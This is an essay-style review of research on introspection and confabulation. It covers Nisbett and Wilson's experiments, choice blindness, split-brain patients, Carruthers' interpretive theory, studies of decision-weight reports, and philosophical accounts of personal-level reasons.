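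Other researchers have reported chaining without awareness. In a 2012 experiment by François Ric and Dominique Muller, an invisible instruction apparently led people to add two invisible digits. But a preregistered replication did not find the effect in two experiments with many participants and stricter checks on what they had seen. Reverberi and colleagues' result with a hidden premise is easier to reconcile with the theory, because the other premise was visible and people had to draw only one inference.

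Chateau-Laurent, Eliasmith and Thill (2020), in *A spiking neural architecture for conscious chaining of mental operations*, built a computer simulation of how the workspace might chain mental operations. Separate groups of simulated neurons carry out operations such as addition and comparison. Information outside the workspace has only a brief, local effect. Once selected for the workspace, it persists, and the model can send it to whichever group needs it next. The model can perform three tasks, each chaining operations in a different way. This shows that a workspace is enough for chaining, though the brain might use some other method.

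None of these experiments asked people to report the intermediate sum. The theory predicts that they could, because the broadcast that delivers the 6 to the comparison process should also deliver it to speech. Ericsson and Simon would expect the same as long as the task remained deliberate. After enough practice, people might learn that 4 means "larger" and skip the addition, leaving no 6 to report.

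### Delays that people do not notice

Limited capacity allows a different test. If the workspace can handle only one demanding decision at a time, a second has to wait. Psychologists already knew of a delay like this, the *psychological refractory period*. When two tasks come in quick succession, people respond to the second more slowly than they would if it came alone.

Slides for a lecture at the Collège de France (2026) describe a typical dual-task experiment by Mariano Sigman and Dehaene. Participants pressed keys with their right hand to answer a number-comparison task, then with their left to judge the pitch of a tone. The tone came at the same time as the number or 300, 900 or 1,200 milliseconds later. The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the stimulus, deciding and responding. In this account, perceiving and responding in one task can overlap with any stage of the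 other, but the two decisions cannot overlap.

Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, deciding 300 and responding 100, so that either task alone would take 500. If both stimuli appear together, the first decision runs from 100 to 400 milliseconds. The brain has perceived the second stimulus by 100 but cannot start deciding about it until 400, so the second response comes at 800. If the second stimulus appears 300 milliseconds after the first, the brain can decide about it without waiting, and the second task again takes 500.

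In *Limits on introspection*, Corallo, Sackur and colleagues (2008) tested whether people notice the wait. After each trial, participants estimated how long they had taken to respond. Their estimates closely tracked their actual times when they had one task, but when they had two, their estimates for the second did not reflect the delay at all. In the example above, people would give about the same estimate whether the response had taken 500 milliseconds or 800.

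Marti, Sackur and colleagues (2010), in *Mapping introspection's blind spot*, asked participants on every trial for four estimates of when they had perceived the stimuli, made their decisions and responded. The researchers used these estimates to reconstruct how an average trial had seemed to participants, then compared it with the measured times. Participants estimated the length of their decisions well, but were largely unaware that processing of the second stimulus had been delayed while they dealt with the first. The researchers concluded that people become conscious of the second stimulus only when the first task releases the central process. On that reading, participants' estimates are accurate for the period when the stimulus was in the workspace but omit everything before it.

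Sigman and Dehaene's brain recordings give this some independent support. The *P3b*, a late electrical wave that workspace theorists regard as a sign of ignition, was delayed during the dual task. But the P3b could also reflect the decision itself, which everyone agrees happens late.

People may instead have inferred their response times partly from how difficult the task seemed. In a later paper, Marti and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can depend on perceived difficulty and on people's own movements. If people judge their speed partly from difficulty, and the tone is equally easy to classify whenever it comes, they will give the same estimate whether or not they had to wait. Ericsson and Simon predicted that people would make inferences like this about information they had not attended to. Making two rapid responses and then answering several questions also places heavy demands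 on memory.

In later experiments, people could lay out a whole trial on a timeline. They missed the delay when a sound came before a picture, but noticed it when the picture came first. A bottleneck shared by both senses should hide the delay in either order, so this result makes it less certain that people miss the delay because conscious perception itself is late. The original finding has still been replicated several times, so people do often overlook a substantial delay in their own processing.

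### Block's argument that experience exceeds report

The philosopher Ned Block accepts that something like a global workspace explains what people can report, but denies that it explains everything they experience. He distinguishes *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning and report, from *phenomenal consciousness*, what it is like to have an experience. In *Perceptual Consciousness Overflows Cognitive Access* (2011), he argues that people experience more than the workspace can hold.

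The argument relies on an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They typically said they had seen all or nearly all of the letters, but could name only about four of the twelve. In other trials, he played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters vanished to indicate which row to report. People could then name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know in advance which row it would be, they must briefly have had information about roughly nine letters.

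Block accepts people's reports that they saw all the letters. If they did, and the workspace holds only about four, then they experienced specific letters that had not entered the workspace. Workspace theorists reply that the other letters were preconscious. On their view, people are aware that the display is full of letters, and perhaps of fragments of several, and the letters in one row enter the workspace once the tone directs attention to that row.

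Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider reported evidence for the workspace theorists' view in 2009. They replaced some letters with rotated or mirror-reversed ones in rows that participants did not have to report. Many participants still believed they had seen only ordinary letters, so the impression of seeing every letter may depend a good deal on expectation. Block can answer that people might experience an odd shape in detail without classifying it as odd. This seems difficult to exclude by experiment, because any evidence about what participants experienced has to come from something they do.

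The outcome matters less for report, because both sides agree that the person could report any one of about nine letters if the experimenter asked immediately, but could not report all nine. Being able to report any one item is therefore different from being able to report them all.

### The Cogitate experiments

Most experiments that support the workspace theory come from researchers who favour it. The Cogitate Consortium tried to remedy this with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and its predictions before other researchers collect the data. It tested the workspace theory against integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another and locates it mainly towards the back of the cortex. The consortium published the results in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal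 workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for half a second, one second or one and a half. They pressed a button for certain targets, so most pictures required no response. The researchers measured brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, sensors outside the head and, in some patients, electrodes inside the brain. Workspace theorists predicted that activity in the prefrontal cortex would carry information about what people saw, even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. They also predicted a burst of activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, because the contents of the workspace would change both times.

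The consortium could decode the category of a picture from prefrontal activity, and found that coordination between frontal and early visual areas depended on what the picture showed. Both results fit the workspace theory. But the second burst was generally absent, and prefrontal activity carried little information about some features people could plainly see, such as which way a face was turned. Integrated information theory also did badly on one of its main predictions, because areas at the back of the cortex did not stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible.

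Dehaene and other workspace theorists replied that the task gave people no reason to attend to a picture's disappearance, so the disappearance may never have entered the workspace. They also objected that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment did not compare stimuli people saw with stimuli they missed. The first reply is plausible for people who were only watching for targets. But the theorists had made their prediction for this task, so they need separate evidence that the second burst occurs when people do notice the disappearance.

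People can easily say which way a face is turned, so the missing information about direction could threaten the theory's account of report. If that information reaches speech through a network centred partly on the prefrontal cortex, it should be present there when people report the direction. In most trials, however, nobody asked participants to report it. The information may have remained in the visual areas, available on request, or the prefrontal cortex may have represented it in a pattern too fine for the instruments to detect.

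## How people explain their own choices

A person who says they preferred a face because of its smile is describing the face and also claiming that the smile influenced their choice. They know about the smile and the choice, but it is less clear how they could know that one led to the other. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no access to this link, and that they usually answer from their general beliefs about what causes behaviour.

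### Stockings, cords and detergents

Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known result by accident. While trying unsuccessfully to manipulate the smell of clothes on display in shops, they noticed that the position of the clothes affected people's choices. In one display, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected it, almost everyone said no, and most looked worried, as if they had misunderstood the question or doubted the interviewer's sanity.

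Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When participants had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion. They typically found the solution within 45 seconds, but explained it with remarks such as "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Some participants had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said this hint had helped them and denied that the moving cord had.

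In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. When the experimenter suggested that the pairs had influenced them, about a third agreed that they probably had, but these answers did not match the pairs' actual effects. For one target word, the number of students who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pairs had probably affected.

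People also reported influences that had no detectable effect. Students watched a documentary while someone ran a power saw in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations where they expected participants to be wrong, which would normally make such errors look more common than they are. But they were poor at predicting what would influence participants. Most of the factors they expected to have an effect had none, and many that they expected to have no effect did have one.

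### Comparing participants with observers

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging which causes are plausible. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, then checked that none of their enemies had come. The answer may well be true, but psychologists would still call it *confabulation*, a sincere explanation of one's own behaviour given without access to its actual causes.

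To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long description of a woman applying to be a counsellor in a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and then rated how each detail had affected each judgement. Other women, the observers, did not read the application and only answered questions such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

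The table gives the correlations Nisbett and Wilson reported. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Participants' reports and observers' predictions | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | –0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

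Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what ought to count. Observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same shared theories. They also proposed a stricter test of awareness, which requires a person's report to be both correct and more accurate than an observer's guess. A person who passes has *privileged access*, meaning access to their own states that an observer with the same outward evidence lacks.

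The agreement about intelligence is weaker evidence than it looks, because if participants and observers are both nearly always right, they will agree wherever their answers come from. The shared errors about liking are stronger evidence, because two groups are unlikely to make the same mistakes by chance. But each correlation compares only five details, so one unusual result can change it a good deal.

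### Objections to the experiments

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 with *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, and other critics soon followed. MacCoun (1983) reviews their objections in *In Search of Introspection*. The most important is that each participant in these experiments saw only one version of the materials. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never read the same application without it, and the experimenters could detect the coffee's effect only by comparing groups. It seems unfair to expect her to know from a single case what they could not. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, mocks the inference that participants who fail to name the manipulated variable don't understand their own behaviour.

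Suppose that 40 of 100 shoppers chose the pair of stockings on the far right, and that 25 would have chosen it if position made no difference. If position only ever attracts people to the right, it changed the choices of 15 of the 40. The other 25 would be correct to say that they would have chosen the same pair anyway, but no shopper could tell from one choice which group they were in. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that participants may often have been right to name something else as the more important cause, and that some shoppers may have denied an effect of position to avoid looking silly. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner similarly argued that the results could reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected.

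The objection has less force if introspection is supposed to reveal causes directly. A teacher can notice that bad handwriting is making them irritable, and that they are marking an essay down because of it, without marking a neat copy for comparison. If people had that kind of access to every influence, the shoppers would have noticed that the last pair's position affected their choice. The experiments are therefore evidence that people cannot observe everything that affects them, but much weaker evidence that they cannot observe any of it.

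Smith and Miller also objected to the statistics. Nisbett and Bellows had averaged the reports across participants, which hides whether each woman knew what had influenced her own judgement. If half of them liked the applicant more for spilling the coffee, half liked her less, and all of them reported this correctly, both averages would be close to zero. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data person by person and found small but significant correlations. Women who said that a detail had raised their judgement tended to give above-average judgements.

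Peter White had each participant make 32 judgements. Participants read four pieces of information about a fictitious person, rated how much they liked him, and estimated how much each piece had affected their rating. Some gave these estimates immediately and others a week later, when they had presumably forgotten the process and could rely only on general theories. MacCoun reports that the immediate estimates were significantly more accurate for three of the traits. White found that this advantage disappeared when he averaged across participants, as Nisbett and Bellows had done.

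*A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed White's data and found no evidence that memory of the process had improved accuracy. MacCoun's own experiment was consistent with this. Participants judged 32 people, in some cases while thinking aloud or attending carefully to the task, and reported either immediately or a week later. Their reports were more accurate than chance, but neither the instructions nor the delay significantly affected accuracy.

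Other evidence favoured the critics. Wright and Rip (1981) asked 140 high-school students and their parents to rank 32 imaginary colleges, then to say how much each feature had mattered to them and to the other members of their family. People described their own rankings significantly more accurately than their relatives did, even though the relatives had done the same task and had known them for years. But Weiss and Brown found no such advantage for mood. Women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with the weather, the day of the week and other possible influences. At the end, their beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the patterns in their records, and observers gave almost identical answers. Each woman had experienced many combinations of these influences, so her errors cannot be due to seeing only one version of the materials.

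### Whether people report a process or its contents

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people have private knowledge, which they called access to *content*. People know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they plan to do, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, reported imagining monkeys swinging from trees just as the solution appeared. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the image may have occurred and may have helped, but denied that it was the process that solved the problem.

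Smith and Miller replied that this distinction between content and process makes the claim impossible to refute. If an accurate report always counts as a report of content, nobody can report a process. White added that any process can be divided into smaller ones, so an intermediate result at one level of description may be part of the process at another. Fodor's claim about outputs faces the same difficulty.

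In 1980, Nisbett and Lee Ross asked only whether people know that a particular response depended on a particular influence, which experimenters can test without deciding what a process is. But someone could know a good deal about how they decided without knowing everything that caused the decision. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused knowing how one decided with knowing what caused the decision. A shopper who says that the last pair felt softest may be describing the decision accurately. The pair may really have felt softer and been chosen for that reason, even though its position caused the impression.

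The position itself may not have been the cause either. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) suggests that shoppers may have compared the stockings one after another from left to right. A shopper who keeps the most recent pair whenever it seems no worse than the others will often end up with the pair on the far right. If the same shopper went from right to left, they would often end up with the pair on the far left. They would then be correct to deny that being on the right mattered, and a question about the order in which they handled the stockings would have been a fairer test.

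### The split-brain interpreter

The stocking experiment is difficult to interpret because nobody knows exactly what caused each choice. Michael Gazzaniga studied a small group of patients for whom the cause was clearer. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. In most people, the left half controls speech and the right hand, and receives visual information from the right of the point they are looking at. The right half controls the left hand and receives visual information from the left. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to the half that cannot speak.

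In the most famous case, which Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in 1978, a patient known as P.S. saw a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and then had to point to related pictures. The right hand chose a chicken and the left hand chose a shovel, which suits the snow. When Gazzaniga asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The speaking half of the brain had seen the left hand choose the shovel but had not seen the snow, so it presumably worked out a reason from the information it had.

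Gazzaniga called the system responsible the *interpreter*. In his account, the left half of the brain continually produces explanations for what the person does and feels, even when it has no information about the real cause. Other patients behaved similarly. When one patient's right hemisphere received the written instruction to walk, he got up and, when asked why, said he was going to fetch a drink.

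P.S. gave two explanations with apparently equal ease, and the one about the claw and the chicken was probably correct. Fluency and confidence are therefore poor signs that an explanation draws on the real cause. The case shows that people can invent a reason when the real one is unavailable, and may do so instead of saying "I don't know". It does not show how often the real reason is unavailable to people with intact brains, because surgery had removed the normal route by which information about the snow would have reached P.S.'s speech.

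### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, created a similar gap in healthy people. An experimenter shows the participant photographs of two women's faces and asks them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then hands over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asks for the reasons. On a few of these trials, the experimenter uses a conjuring trick with duplicate cards to hand over the other photograph, so the participant has to explain a choice they did not make.

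Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps, including those they mentioned only in an interview afterwards. In the remaining trials they explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed more swaps but were too embarrassed to say so. Hall (2010) reports the same effect in an experiment where people tasted or smelled two products and then explained their preference while sampling the one they had rejected. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

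The explanations are more relevant to introspection than the failure to notice the swaps. If people normally report their real reasons, their explanations of swapped photographs should sound different, perhaps vaguer or less confident. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) describes a new experiment with 80 participants that tested for such differences. Each participant chose one face from each of 15 pairs, with four seconds per pair, and explained six of the choices. For three of those six, the experimenter had swapped the photographs. Participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps, and the researchers discarded those trials. They then compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, by counting different kinds of words and analysing the explanations' meaning by computer, and found very few differences.

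Participants had a photograph in front of them when they answered, and most of them described it, mentioning large eyes, a nice nose or a kind expression. Two people who each describe an attractive face will use similar words, even if only one of them is describing what attracted them. The comparison therefore shows that a listener cannot easily tell a real reason from an invented one by its wording. It does not show that people confabulate in both cases, though they might.

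Choice blindness also depends on memory. A participant who has forgotten which of two unfamiliar faces they chose has good reason to trust the experimenter, because people rarely hand over the wrong photograph on purpose. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the experiment to test whether better questioning would help. For some choices, a trained interviewer guided participants to recall the moment of choosing and describe what had gone through their minds. With this guidance, participants detected 80% of the swaps.

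Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with help. The result shows that participants kept some record of their choice. But going back over the choice at length may only have helped them remember the face, which would let them notice the wrong photograph without knowing why they had preferred the original. Showing that guidance improves access to reasons would require an independent measure of what influenced the choice, for example by using photographs that differed in only one feature.

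### Carruthers's interpretive theory

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Peter Carruthers used evidence of this kind to argue that people have to work out even what they currently judge, intend or decide, in much the same way as they work out what other people think. His claim is much broader than that of Nisbett and Wilson, who thought that people have direct access to their current evaluations and plans, even if they don't know what caused them.

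The theory assumes something like the global workspace, but Carruthers argues that the brain broadcasts only information in a sensory form, which includes sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and silent speech. A specialised *mindreading* system uses this information to attribute thoughts to people. When someone sees a neighbour picking up an umbrella, the system infers that the neighbour expects rain. When the same person silently says "better take the umbrella", it infers that the person has decided to take one. The system receives neither thought directly. People do not notice that they are interpreting because the process is fast and its steps are hidden from them.

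Under this theory, people still have far more evidence about their own minds than about anyone else's, including inner speech that nobody else can hear. But the theory predicts that they will be wrong about their own thoughts when their behaviour or sensations are misleading. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports an error that fits this prediction. Participants sometimes obtained the face they wanted through an incorrect action, and they rejected it with very high confidence. They seem to have judged what they wanted partly from the movement they had made. This error also changed their later preferences.

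The main objection is that such errors show only that people sometimes interpret themselves. Philosophers such as Alvin Goldman have defended a mixed view, in which people detect their current thoughts directly but have to infer the causes of their behaviour and their past states of mind. Much of the evidence for Carruthers's view concerns those causes and past states. In an experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman that Nisbett and Wilson describe, students who supported busing children to achieve racial integration joined a discussion in which a confederate of the experimenters argued against busing. Most changed their minds, and on average they then recalled having opposed it all along. The students were wrong about their earlier opinion, but they may have known what they thought at each moment.

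Carruthers replies that if people had a direct method as well as an indirect one, they should sometimes be able to tell which they were using, but confabulating feels no different from reporting. He also thinks one mechanism is a simpler explanation than two. The first point is fair but not decisive, because people are often wrong about how they know something and may mistake an inference for an observation. The second is weak on its own, since brains often have more than one way to do a job.

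Another difficulty comes from Russell Hurlburt's research, in which people carry a beeper and note what they were experiencing just before it sounded. They sometimes report a definite thought without words or images, such as wondering whether a friend will arrive by car. If these reports are accurate, there was apparently no sensory evidence to interpret. Carruthers can answer that the mindreading system used the situation and the person's recent behaviour, or that the person failed to notice images that were there. It is hard to see how an experimenter could rule this out.

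The dispute is partly about what counts as introspection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people would use the word for someone who learns they are angry by seeing their own face in a mirror. Unlike a mirror, inner speech provides private evidence, but in Carruthers's theory people still have to interpret it as a sign of their mental state.

### Reports of decision weights

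If people mostly explain their choices with shared theories, they should be bad at saying how their own priorities differ from other people's. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, using choices that people make by weighing several things at once. In two of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent. A table listed nine attributes of each home, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered. In another study, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

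The researchers used the choices to estimate how much each attribute had actually mattered. If someone regularly takes the larger home despite its worse kitchen, size must have a larger *weight* than the kitchen. A computer model can search for the weights that best predict all 100 choices. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone multiplies the value of each attribute by its weight and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute or treating every attribute that matters as equally important. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full method, so the older studies had probably compared many people's reports with the wrong model.

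The average correlation between a participant's reported weights and the estimated ones was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute and could score perfectly by naming it. Excluding these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. Participants were less accurate in describing their method. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the combination of shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

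These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home study to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

Nisbett and Wilson also required people to be more accurate than an observer. Morris and colleagues therefore paired new participants with the original ones and showed them every choice their partner had made. These observers had much better evidence than those in the experiment by Nisbett and Bellows and, unlike the original participants, were paid for accuracy. Their average correlation with the estimated weights was still lower than the original participants', by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So people knew something about their own choices that an attentive observer could not work out from the choices.

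It is less certain whether people knew this from noticing how they made the 100 choices. Someone may have learned from years of renting that they hate small homes, and simply report that. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled their partner in background. But preferences vary a great deal among people of similar background, so neither finding rules the explanation out. A more direct control, which Nisbett and Wilson suggested in 1977, is to ask people how much weight they give each feature before they make the choices. If those answers were just as accurate, people could give the later reports without access to the process of choosing.

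The advantage over observers counts against the claim that people's explanations draw only on public theories and public evidence. It does not refute Carruthers either, because a participant who silently says "too small" while rejecting a home could later interpret those words, which no observer can hear.

### Why weights are easier to report than the position of a stocking

Participants in the home study could see each attribute written in a table and had to wait seven seconds before every choice. The experimenters also told them at the start to notice how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report it. Ericsson and Simon expected accurate reports under conditions close to these, because people had attended to the information as they used it. The shoppers had no reason to attend to the position of the stockings, and probably did not think of it as something to consider.

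Repetition may also have helped, since a person who makes 100 choices can notice a pattern in what they reject. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the observers saw the same pattern and did worse, and the women who recorded their mood for two months had little insight despite the repetition. Unlike a choice of home, a mood does not normally result from deliberately comparing the things that affect it.

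The researchers also asked about different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues randomly varied the order of the attributes and of the two homes, but they did not ask participants whether the order had affected them. Some people may have favoured the home on the left, or given more weight to the attributes at the top of the table, without noticing, like the shoppers. People could therefore be good at reporting the considerations they deliberately weighed and bad at detecting other influences on the same choice. Wright and Rip's findings on colleges and Weiss and Brown's on moods fit this division reasonably well.

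The division is probably less clear in ordinary life. Few real choices come with a table of attributes, and people may be less aware of attributes that nobody has listed for them. They may also be unwilling to notice or admit some of what they weigh, such as a job applicant's race. Even in the home study, individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and how insightful people thought they were did not predict their accuracy.

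Morris and colleagues suggest a way to test whether people have access to a choice or only know their own habits. An experimenter could change how much weight people give to different attributes in a way they would not expect, as researchers have since done with language models, and then ask what had changed. Subtle visual cues are known to shift these weights in people. Someone who correctly reported that traffic had begun to matter more to them could not be relying on what they already knew about themselves. They might still have worked it out from their recent choices, so the experiment would again need observers who had seen the same choices.

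## Whether information one cannot report can be one's reason

In 2002 Timothy Wilson concluded that people's explanations of their own responses are as much guesswork as their explanations of other people's. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, thinks that psychologists have drawn this conclusion too quickly. The argument for distrusting stated reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. People's behaviour comes from steps that they cannot access.
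2. A stated reason is true only if it names what produced the behaviour.
3. So the reasons that people state are unreliable.

The premise about access is true of some steps and false of others. Nobody can report the difference in when a sound reaches each ear, but people doing mental arithmetic can usually report the number they are carrying. If the premise is only that some steps are hidden, the argument works only if a true reason has to name those steps too. Ordinary explanations don't meet that standard. An investigator who says a faulty heater caused a house fire can be right, even though the fire also needed oxygen. If a true reason has to name only one important cause, people can often give it, because a cause they know about may work through steps they know nothing about.

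Even if both premises were true as stated, they would not show that stated reasons are unreliable, because people who lack access to a cause can still name it correctly by applying a good theory. Participants in Nisbett and Wilson's study did this when they explained their judgements of an applicant's intelligence. The argument also has to show that people guess badly when they lack access, and how well they guess varies from case to case.

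### Explaining a person and explaining a brain

Suppose someone waves across a street and says, "I waved because it was Anna." Their visual system recognised Anna from measurements of her face that the speaker knows nothing about. The statement can still be true, since the speaker would not have waved at a stranger. The measurements explain how the speaker recognised Anna, and the fact that it was Anna explains why they waved.

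The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished these two kinds of explanation in 1969. *Personal* explanations concern people and their sensations, beliefs and activities, while *subpersonal* explanations concern brains and events in the nervous system. In one of his examples, once we have said that a person is in pain, knows where it hurts and reacted because of it, we have nothing to add about the person, and any further explanation has to be about their nerves.

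Hornsby's *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000) defends Dennett's original distinction with an example. If you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster, other people may know that you would have taken a different bus if you had thought differently. They know what difference your thought made without knowing anything about your brain.

Hornsby also makes a stronger claim, that no account of the brain could also explain what a personal explanation explains. Physicists can explain the behaviour of a gas by the motion of its molecules, but Hornsby thinks nobody will ever make sense of a person's reasons by examining what happens inside the person. Many cognitive scientists disagree, and try to explain a person's abilities by the simpler abilities of parts of the brain.

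The reply to the argument from opacity works whoever is right about this. A speaker who has never heard of molecules can truly say that a gas expanded because someone heated it, and the statement remains true after physicists explain the expansion in terms of molecules. Similarly, "I waved because it was Anna" can be true even if the speaker doesn't know how they recognised her. But the reply covers only the reason for waving. If the speaker adds that they recognised Anna by her smile, they are making a claim about how recognition worked, and research on subpersonal processes can show that this claim is false because their visual system relied on her walk.

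Defining the personal level as whatever people can report would be a mistake. English speakers say "cute old purple house" rather than "purple old cute house", but usually can't state the rule. It still seems natural to say that the speaker, and not just some part of the speaker's brain, knows how to order adjectives. Drayson (2014), in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, warns against equating Dennett's distinction with Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) argues that the distinction applies to representations rather than to things in the world. On that reading, the same wave of the hand can have both a personal and a subpersonal explanation.

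### When the stated reason made no difference

Some stated reasons are false at the personal level too. Suppose a manager says they hired a candidate because of her degree. The manager knew about the degree, and it was a good reason to hire her, but they had rejected several people with the same degree. They hired her because she had gone to their old school, and they would have hired her without the degree. We can tell that the stated reason is false without examining the manager's brain.

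Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004) describes him as holding that a reason consists of a belief together with an attitude such as a desire, and that the reasons people act on cause their actions. The speaker's belief that it was Anna caused the wave, but the manager's belief about the degree did not cause the hiring. If Davidson is right, the premise about truth is correct in a weak form. A true reason has to be among the causes of the behaviour, but it doesn't have to include all of them.

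Choice blindness can produce similar cases. If a participant in the experiments of Johansson and colleagues explained a choice by mentioning earrings that only the rejected woman wore, the earrings could not have attracted the participant to the other face.

Asking whether a person would have acted differently without a reason is the obvious but fallible test of whether they acted for it. Someone may take an umbrella because rain is forecast, even though they would have taken it for shade if sun had been forecast.

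### Considerations and the influences behind them

In many real cases, something unnoticed affects which considerations a person acts on. Sandis imagines a Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit, although his moods affect his judgment of them. He finds a reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, but in another mood he might have found it imaginative. In Sandis's view, Moody's reason for the low mark is that the reference was pedestrian, and his mood explains why he saw it that way. Moody is therefore right about what he acted on, even though he is wrong about how reliable his grading is.

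Sandis calls a consideration that someone acts on an *agential reason*, and illustrates the idea with a cow that died of BSE, or mad cow disease. BSE was the reason the cow died, but not the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, the position of the stockings may be the reason shoppers chose the last pair without being any shopper's reason for choosing it. Sandis suggests that the shoppers might have answered differently if the interviewer had asked about influences instead of reasons. This seems doubtful, because nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them when the interviewer asked directly.

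People can also act on a consideration that is false or poorly supported. An advertising agency in the 1950s asked people why they didn't buy kippers, and the main answer was that they disliked the taste. Forty per cent of those who said this had never tasted a kipper. Sandis replies that the supposed taste may still have been their reason for not buying any.

In another study from the period, housewives spent a few weeks trying the same detergent from three boxes of different colours. They complained that the detergent in the yellow box was too strong and that the one in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, and they praised the third. Sandis would say that a woman who then bought the third detergent was acting on her belief that it washed better, and that the colour explains why she believed this. This is plausible because the women formed their opinions over weeks of use.

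It is much less plausible for P.S., the split-brain patient who mentioned cleaning out the chicken shed only after his left hand had pointed to the shovel. Sandis accepts that people sometimes invent considerations they never acted on, but sees no evidence that they do so systematically. To find out how often they do, experimenters would need to know whether a consideration influenced the choice or occurred to the person only afterwards. The stocking experiment did not establish this.

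Even when Sandis is right, a true reason can be a poor guide to what would have changed the outcome. A student who believes Moody's comment will delete the reference to Iglesias, even though waiting until Moody was in a better mood might have helped more.

### Whether a hidden state can justify a belief

The people in these examples can all state a reason, whether or not it is the right one. It is harder to say whether information that a person cannot state could also be their reason. Smithies thinks it could not. On this view, the speaker's conscious experience of seeing Anna justifies the belief that it is Anna, while the measurements of her face help to cause that belief but do not justify it.

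Smithies argues that a belief can justify other beliefs only because it also justifies the person in thinking that they hold it. If a hidden state could justify beliefs about the world without also justifying the person in thinking that they are in that state, someone might be justified in believing "Anna is here, and I have no justification for believing that she is." Smithies holds that nobody could be justified in believing this.

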